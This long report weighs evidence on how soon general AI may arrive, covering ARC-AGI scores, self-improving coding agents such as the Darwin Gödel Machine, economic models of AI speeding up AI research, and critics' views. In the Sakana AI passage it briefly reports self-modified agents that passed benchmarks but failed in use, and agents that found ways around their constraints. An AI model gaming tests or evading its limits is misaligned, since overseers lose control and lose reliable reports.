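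Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven more doublings. That is about 20 months at one doubling every 89 days, or nearly four years at the 196-day pace of the whole series since 2019. It is less clear what a model with a one-year horizon could do. It would fail half of its attempts at year-long tasks, and if b is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. METR's tasks also need to be self-contained and easy to score, which is the condition that limits AlphaEvolve, and most of a manager's work over a year is neither.

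### When a test falls

One can read a perfect score as proof that the gap has closed or that the test measured something narrower than its name suggested. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of always choosing the second reading. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then, after Huang's announcement, appealed to the more demanding list from his bet with Brundage. The complaint is partly fair. ARC Prize had named learning efficiency in advance as one thing that would separate people from machines, and Astra then learned the games in fewer actions than people did. It would be unreasonable to decide afterwards that this ability never mattered.

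ARC Prize had stated at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. The test's games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. Astra's results elsewhere were much less even. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 29.8% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. These percentages don't measure how close Astra is to human ability, and neither comes with a human score for comparison, but they do show that its mastery of unfamiliar games had not carried over to unfamiliar work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

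Such weaknesses may not last long. Two months after Astra's release, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model had no explicit training for some of the robot tasks it can do. The model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench.

How quickly models master new tests is probably better evidence than any one score. The first ARC puzzles lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about sixteen months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. If models were only learning each test's tricks, a new kind of test should have lasted longer than that. But by 2026 the companies were also spending far more and knew which tests people watched, so three intervals aren't enough to tell how much of the speedup came from more general models and how much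 from more effort.

Low scores at the launch of a test are weaker evidence than they appear. Designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so the best models start near zero however capable they are. This resembles the observation selection effect. o3's 3% and Opus 4.6's 0.50% partly reflect the designers' choice of tasks. A test not built around the models' known failures would be more informative. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes one in which a human judge invents the task and reveals it to the machine only when the test begins.

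ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. The leading models will probably start with low scores again on whatever test it builds. It would be useful to know how many draft tasks the designers discarded because a model could already do them. If that number keeps growing from one test to the next, the remaining gap is shrinking, even though every new test opens with a score near zero.

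## AI systems that search for better AI systems

If AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, how soon it arrives depends partly on whether AI systems help look for them. Suppose people working without AI would need twenty years. AI tools that doubled the pace of research would reduce that to ten, and the wait could be even shorter if those tools helped people build better ones. Any estimate of how far away AGI is therefore has to account for the research that AI systems can do.

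*Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating loop in which AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them. The term covers anything from an agent that rewrites its own tools to a model that designs and trains its successor. Most published experiments are on agents that rewrite their own tools.

### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once described a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about a real AI system, since a new tool may help one language model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

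1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
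5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The parent's job in step 3 is itself a programming task, so an agent that scores better on the tests should also be better at improving itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so the search overstated its performance. The agents had learned useful techniques that human engineers already knew: viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, keeping track of earlier attempts, and making several attempts and having a model choose among them.

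Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, improved agents could not help produce later improvements. Scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when agents could improve themselves. Ordinary search therefore produced more than half of the gain, and self-improvement added the rest. How much self-improvement added is uncertain, since the ten-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks.

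The system could not change the language model's weights, the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests. The Polyglot results suggest that the fixed model was a serious limit. The agents there used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole search achieved. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude, so the search added hardly anything for the stronger model. The improvements found on SWE-bench transferred much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%.

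### Successors that change more

The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent may edit. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at a task, such as reviewing papers, doesn't by itself make an agent better at editing code.

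On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. In a second task, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper, and the new system's median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format; random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing hand-designed reviewer scored 0.63. The old system scored 0.59 after people adapted it to the task by hand, which was not significantly different from the new system's 0.71.

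Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents had become better at making improvements. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, and used them to improve a program for grading olympiad mathematics. These agents produced substantially better graders within 50 attempts, while the original agent made little or no improvement. The evolved agents had developed general methods, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking performance. This is the best evidence so far that skill at improving agents can transfer between fields. But the language models and tasks stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

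*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. These systems, too, mainly change the software around a model.

Changing the model itself requires new training, which takes much more computation. Jiang (2026) tried this on a tiny scale in *DARWIN*, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the training code of small networks that imitate Shakespeare, and found no significant improvement. The best network across five generations had an error 2% lower than the baseline's, but the best one in the last generation was slightly worse than the baseline, and more than a third of the training runs failed.

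Larger projects have done better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In one, by the company Prime Intellect, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing the models' safety tests doesn't mention this contribution.

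Sakana AI, which took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement. The company claims that self-improvement can work with modest amounts of computation, and cites the 150 samples ShinkaEvolve needed for its circle-packing result. Gideoni and colleagues found that much simpler methods came close to that result, so it is weak support for such a broad claim. Sakana AI also presents its AI Scientist as capable of fully automated scientific discovery. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which the system submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI's account of its failures is more informative than these claims. It reports that some of its agents' changes to themselves passed benchmarks and then failed in use, and that some agents found ways around their constraints.

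### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe the loop in their own research, but outsiders can check little of what they report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) begins with public evidence, such as results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

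*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of Anthropic's internal figures. Lines of code added per engineer per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In a survey, staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

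Even if AI really made coding four times as fast, research would speed up by less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, there is now so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its former time, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would still go only twice as fast.

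The same limit applies if AI takes over whole projects. If it finished a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has outlined three ways this could continue, according to a summary in The Decoder. Progress could stall because of limits on energy or chips, people could keep setting the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI systems could take over their own development completely. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has not seen progress level off so far, and it believes it is on the second path.

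### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues designed an outside test of whether agents can handle a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to represent and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it has processed before.

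Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but the agents solved all the technical problems in the research itself. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

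The agents had more trouble deciding what to do. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-made or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although neither paper met the standard they had been told to aim for. Their papers were also too long for the conference.

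The agents had access to AI reviewers, and one that was built into the system rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims rather than starting again with a better idea. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, engineers could use their judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning. This test can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

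Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the agents had days to do work that had taken the authors months. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, the results fit reasonably well with Anthropic's account of its own research, in which agents do a great deal of technical work and people decide which work is worth doing.

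### When improvement speeds up or fades

AI can help with AI research without setting off an acceleration. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed number of computers. It has just spent 12 months halving the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so suppose the next halving takes twice as much work. The improved model also helps with that work and makes the laboratory f times as productive. The next halving then takes

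12 × 2/f months.

If the same thing happens after every halving, the result depends on whether f is above or below 2.

| f | Months for successive halvings | Halvings in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12, 15, 19, 23, … | 3 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 5 |
| 2.5 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, … | no limit in the formula |

With f = 1.6, AI makes the laboratory 60% more productive with each halving, but progress still slows down. With f = 2.5, each halving takes 80% as long as the one before. Starting from 12 months, the times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so the formula implies infinitely many halvings within five years.

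No real laboratory could do that. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that in finite systems, frictions usually reduce the growth rate long before the quantity becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when this will happen to automated AI research, and recommend tracking both the frictions and the degree of automation.

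Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom are economists, express the condition in terms of *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. They multiply three of them:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability).

The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find. If the laboratory gets no more people or computers, AI can still keep accelerating its own progress when the product is above 1, but progress gradually slows when it is below 1. This is the same kind of threshold as f = 2 in the example.

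### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the three terms. They take the return to research to be 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. This matches the example's assumption that each halving takes twice as much work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself, research productivity must therefore roughly double with every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

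The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would average about 9% per point. In the example, a 9% gain makes f about 1.5, so each halving would take about a third longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

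That conclusion is reasonable, but small changes to the inputs could reverse it. The gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points had raised productivity only 1.2-fold, the last eight would have raised it 3.3-fold, and the recent gain would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed.

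Other corrections make the loop look weaker. The fourfold figure is a self-estimate and probably too high. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, each unit of research effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes.

Even a loop that passed the threshold could run into a shortage of something AI doesn't provide, such as computation for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation for work other than final training runs. A laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips would have a very long queue for experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results are inconclusive.

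Better algorithms also seem to help large models more than small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, a laboratory whose computing power stopped growing might invent improvements it could not use. Researchers may also have found methods suited to large models because they expected bigger computers every year, and might otherwise have found different ones.

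A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI may rapidly speed up one part of training until the other parts take up nearly all the remaining time. For instance, AlphaEvolve sped up one operation by 23%, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

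Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which creates a second loop. This loop could relieve some of the shortages, but it is slower and depends on things outside the laboratory. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Known methods and new ideas

Nearly all the successes described here came from optimising something that already existed. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a working agent and a test, and Prime Intellect's agents started with a working training program and a way to time it. Inventing a method also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and recognising when an approach has failed. The agents in the NeurIPS test did worst at these tasks.

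An automated search for better AI systems can find new ideas within a space that people have defined. In 2025, for example, a computer learned a new reinforcement-learning rule, although people had chosen the rule's form and the games used to test it.

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. AI's ability to raise benchmark scores could improve at an accelerating pace while its judgement and its ability to learn in unfamiliar settings improved slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

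They also describe how a narrow acceleration could spread. A system searching only for higher benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very little data and keep updating their weights during use. Hassabis considers this kind of continual learning one of the missing ideas. To find it, a search would probably need a benchmark that rewards small steps towards it.

How much this matters for AGI depends on whether progress comes mostly from small changes or from open-ended research. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and agents are already good at finding small changes when they can measure the result. If AGI needs only more of these, AI systems could do much of the remaining work even if they never become original researchers. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends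 on open-ended research. They plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

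## What critics say current methods lack

The agents that attempted two NeurIPS papers ran hundreds of experiments but chose poorly which ideas to pursue. Their developers could train the next model on more research tasks, or conclude that the training method itself is inadequate. Leading researchers disagree about which response is right, even when they identify the same weaknesses.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, calls present deep learning "weak and inefficient" and asks for "fundamentally new ideas" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun, who said before he left Meta in 2025 that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of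 OpenAI, who says that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

In 2024, before reasoning models appeared, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He complained that language models were drawing attention away from other approaches. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October. The rapid progress on Chollet's own tests since 2024 makes such a long delay harder to believe.

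Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could provide most of the same benefits. Hassabis's view is between the two. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved in April, but by the autumn he was "updating nearer and nearer" in his estimate of when AGI would arrive.

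Several researchers have founded companies to look for new methods. Fortune (2026) names Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs, along with start-ups by Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind. Investors take the critics seriously enough to fund these companies, but the companies' work has not yet shown that the critics are right.

### Continual learning

A language model's parameters don't change when users correct it, so it can improve only through text in its prompt or another training run. A person who makes a mistake at work can usually do better the next day. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton finds it strange that anyone claims PhD-level expertise for "something that doesn't learn at all anymore".

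Engineers could update a network's parameters after every conversation, but the new training would damage what the network had already learned. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it can happen even in a network with a single parameter w. Suppose the old knowledge is correct at w = 1, a new fact is correct at w = 3, and the error is the squared distance from the correct value. Training on the new fact alone moves w to 3 and raises the old error from 0 to 4. Training on both together moves w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A second parameter, used only for the new fact, would bring both errors to zero.

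Companies mostly train on old and new material together. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, says the coding company Cursor gathers data from many users and then updates its autocomplete model in one large batch. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning because one user can't teach the model something that only that user needs.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first gives each parameter its own step size in gradient descent, which the system learns from experience. Most step sizes would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge. The second, *continual backprop*, keeps adding units with random parameters, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

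Most of the published evidence is about the second change. In a 2024 *Nature* paper by Sutton and colleagues, a standard network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, with a new pair for each task in a long series. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, and continual backprop prevented this decline. But the network was losing its ability to learn new things, which is a different fault from forgetting old ones. Nobody has shown that the two changes together stop a large language model from forgetting. Javed doubts that anyone can add them to an existing model, and would train a new one from scratch.

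No standard test measures continual learning in leading models. The closest is a 2025 assessment of long-term memory storage by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-5 scored zero.

### Lasting memory

Memory is a narrower requirement, since a system can remember a fact without getting better at anything. An assistant without enough memory loses track of decisions made earlier in a long project. Notes, searchable files and compaction already supply some memory, as the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

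The difficulty grows with the length of the work. An agent that produces 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a working year of 2,000 hours will produce 360 million tokens. If its context holds a million, it can see less than 0.3% of that record at once, and it must choose what to write down before it knows what will matter. People forget most of their working year too, so this alone doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage.

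Notes also work badly for anything that is hard to put into words. Javed cites people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn it by watching their feet, and they could hardly do so by reading instructions. The gap is more serious for jobs that consist more of skills like this. Brockman's confidence in notes seems reasonable for office procedures, but less so for a surgeon's or a negotiator's judgement.

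### Learning from few examples

People need far less text than language models do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times the child's total. Even someone who read 250 words a minute for four hours a day over forty years would read only about 900 million words, or about 1/30,000 of Qwen3's total.

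LeCun has long argued that this comparison leaves out the senses. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much as the text used to train Qwen3. LeCun takes this as a reason to train on video. It does less to explain why people learn so quickly, because children born blind also learn to talk and reason, without any of those visual data.

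Another objection is that evolution does part of an animal's training before it is born. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that training on internet text is a kind of "crappy evolution". Animals are born with a great deal built in (a newborn zebra runs within hours), whereas a network starts with random numbers and acquires a comparable foundation by imitating what people wrote. He thinks the result is a different kind of mind from an animal's. Amodei similarly places training between evolution and an individual's learning.

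The objection is partly right, but evolution could have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. The genome has room for a learning algorithm, a rough wiring plan and some drives, but not for encyclopaedic knowledge. Sutskever adds that people also learn quickly in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for. He concludes that people have a better learning method. If so, evolution mainly contributed the inner algorithm that engineers are still looking for.

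Machines can learn from little data in some settings. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero exceeded typical human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each. Astra, once trained, needed fewer actions than people to master most levels of ARC-AGI-3. If training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, it is fair to compare an adult's learning with a trained model's learning within a session, and the gap between those two has become much smaller. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless it has written it down.

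Storing such lessons in a model's parameters would require efficient learning there too. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that retains what it learns but learns 100 times more slowly than a person. If a colleague needs five or ten demonstrations of a task, this assistant would need 500 to 1,000, and few employers would bother to provide them.

### Models of the physical world

A *world model* is what a system uses to predict what will happen next, including the results of each action it might take. LeCun thinks it is the main thing language models lack. Sutton also lists it as missing in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), along with continual learning, planning and knowledge that the agent builds for itself.

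In 2025 Meta released the IntPhys 2 test, which shows possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. People nearly always recognised the impossible ones, but the models tested did little better than guessing. Robot tests suggest a similar weakness, though RoboDojo scores more than doubled between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Video is harder to predict than text, because a model that has to get every pixel right wastes effort on unpredictable details such as moving leaves. LeCun's approach avoids this by using one network to turn a clip into a list of numbers and another to predict the numbers for a hidden part of the clip, so both can leave out whatever can't be predicted. Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan a robot arm's movements by comparing the predicted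 results of different actions, which makes it a world model, though one that covers a very small part of the world. Meta reported in 2025 that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time.

Sutton overstated the gap when he told Sequoia that the field had "no instances" of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero, which Silver and others built at DeepMind in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves in Go, chess and Atari games and searched through those predictions. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on *self-discovered abstractions*, which is easier to defend. A robot that decides what to do ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions on an eight-hour journey, but a person plans the journey as a handful of steps, such as getting to the airport. Engineers can supply these abstractions by hand, but Sutton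 wants agents to discover them.

Javed also thinks it a "big mistake" to train on artificial data, because the world is more complicated than any simulator. His interviewers pointed out that some newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators, and that the agent should do this for itself. The method therefore takes a lot of human labour, but a company that can pay for it may still get a capable system.

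### Creating new concepts

Critics say language models only recombine ideas that people already have. Scientists sometimes solve a problem by inventing a new idea, as Newton and Leibniz did with the derivative. Mathematics is the best place to test whether models can do this too, because even an unexpected proof can be checked.

In February 2026 Scientific American called AI "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". The same month, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research questions unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. A model later settled a well-known question of Erdős's using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes this as the first historically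 significant proof by an AI. Mathematicians improved on the proof within weeks and used related techniques on other problems.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, on problems where it said the main result had not been improved for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) avoids some of this selection bias by using existing lists of open problems. It finds that people solved three problems from five well-known lists with AI's help in 2026, and calls this weak evidence that discovery has sped up.

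The February judgement was therefore out of date within months, but the more specific criticism has lasted longer. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from the same summer, acknowledges that AI systems search and recombine very well but finds no case in which one had built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematicians judge a concept's importance by using it, often for years, and models had been proving significant theorems for only a few months. Much human originality also consists of combining distant ideas, as the Erdős proof did. No test from 2025 or 2026 measures the creation of concepts. Such a test would be hard to design because the evaluator would have to recognise a good idea that nobody had seen before.

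### What an impressive answer proves

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, made the most developed argument that such successes mislead people. When someone talks sensibly about an advanced mathematical structure, listeners infer that the speaker could also recognise it in a new setting, or work out what would change if one of its properties were removed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he calls this a "broken inference" when the speaker is a language model.

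His reason is that developers train models on tasks that are short, easy to score and have many examples. A model can do well on those tasks without the capacity that produces the same answers in people. Suppose 90% of people who understand a theorem can explain it correctly, but only 1% of people who don't understand it can. A correct explanation then multiplies the odds that a person understands the theorem by 90. Now suppose a model trained on thousands of explanations would explain it correctly 90% of the time with understanding and 60% of the time without it. A correct explanation from the model multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Readers may add to the error by reading meaning into a model's output, as *A Bear Case* (2025) argues about models' philosophical writing and brainstorming.

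Benson-Tilsen also describes a "missing update". When a machine does something that people thought required general intelligence, they should raise their estimate of the machine's intelligence but also lower their estimate of how much intelligence the task needs. For example, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

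A commenter on the post replied that learning processes keep producing more than their designers understood. AlphaZero's designers did not have to understand Go as well as it does, and evolution understood nothing. The commenter saw no way to set a firm minimum on how much more powerful a learning process would have to be, and thought the evidence so far suggested a smaller increase than expected. Benson-Tilsen accepted the point about evolution, but answered that training on text goes only a little way beyond the data and that AlphaZero's knowledge, however deep, is confined to its games.

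Since 2023, models have mastered games that came with no instructions and proved theorems that had no known proof. They had no finished answer to imitate, which counts against part of his argument. His other condition has held up better, because games and proofs are easy to score, while the NeurIPS agents failed at deciding what was worth pursuing, which is hard to score.

The commenter is right about the history, but that doesn't settle what learning will produce next. AlphaZero went far beyond its designers at Go because its training rewarded winning. For the same thing to happen with research judgement, something in the training has to reward it. Benson-Tilsen underestimated how far scorable tasks would take the models, but the commenter assumes that the remaining abilities will arrive in the same way.

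His position may also be impossible to disprove, since after each success he can conclude that the task needed less intelligence than people thought. But he did say he would change his mind if a model made new concepts as good as a human scientist's and at a similar rate. He also suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text and seeing whether it could learn to reason about it from a few examples. He later called this test confused, because the idea is spread through so much of physics that nobody could say what to remove. In a later dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argues only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely.

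Another commenter questioned whether new concepts matter much. Scientists rarely invent powerful ones, and most work uses ideas already in books. A system that used existing concepts very well might improve AI research enough to find the missing methods.

### Obstacles that fell and obstacles that lasted

It is as easy to list obstacles that have lasted as earlier ones that turned out to be temporary. People who expect AGI soon often answer critics with a list of the temporary ones. For example, Zvi recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that critics used to gloat over language models' poor mathematics.

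| Obstacle | First described | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks can't learn some very simple functions | 1969, for networks with one layer | Fell in 1986, when backpropagation became known as a way to train several layers |
| Computers can't beat the best Go players | 1997, when an astrophysicist suggested it might take a century | Fell in 2016 |
| Programs can't work out what "it" refers to when the answer needs common sense | 2011, as the Winograd schema test | Fell in 2019, when a language model reached about 90% |
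| New training erases old knowledge | 1989 | Engineers work around it |
| Perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning | 1988, by Moravec | Much improved, but no robot can do general housework |
| Tiny changes to an image can fool a network | 2013 | No general cure |

A list of past obstacles to AI, and whether they were overcome, can support almost any conclusion, depending on which obstacles its author includes. Obstacles with a clear test are easy to remember because they attract effort and are overcome on a known date. Vague ones, such as a lack of understanding, are never officially overcome. The obstacles critics name today are also not a fair sample of all those ever proposed, because they are the ones earlier methods failed to overcome.

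Suppose researchers once faced 20 obstacles, each with a constant chance of being overcome in any year. Ten take 10 years to overcome on average, and the other ten take 100. After 30 years, researchers have overcome about 12 of the 20, or 60%. More than nine in ten of the remaining eight or so are hard ones, so researchers will overcome only about 30% of those remaining in the next 30 years, half of what the past rate would suggest. The growth in money and researchers since 2020 could more than make up for this, so the history doesn't support the sceptics' view either.

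### How long a missing idea might take

Even if AGI needs a new idea, that idea may not be far away. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If a period has lasted t years, the chance that it will last at least s more is t/(t + s). The transformer, the type of network behind language models, was then nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

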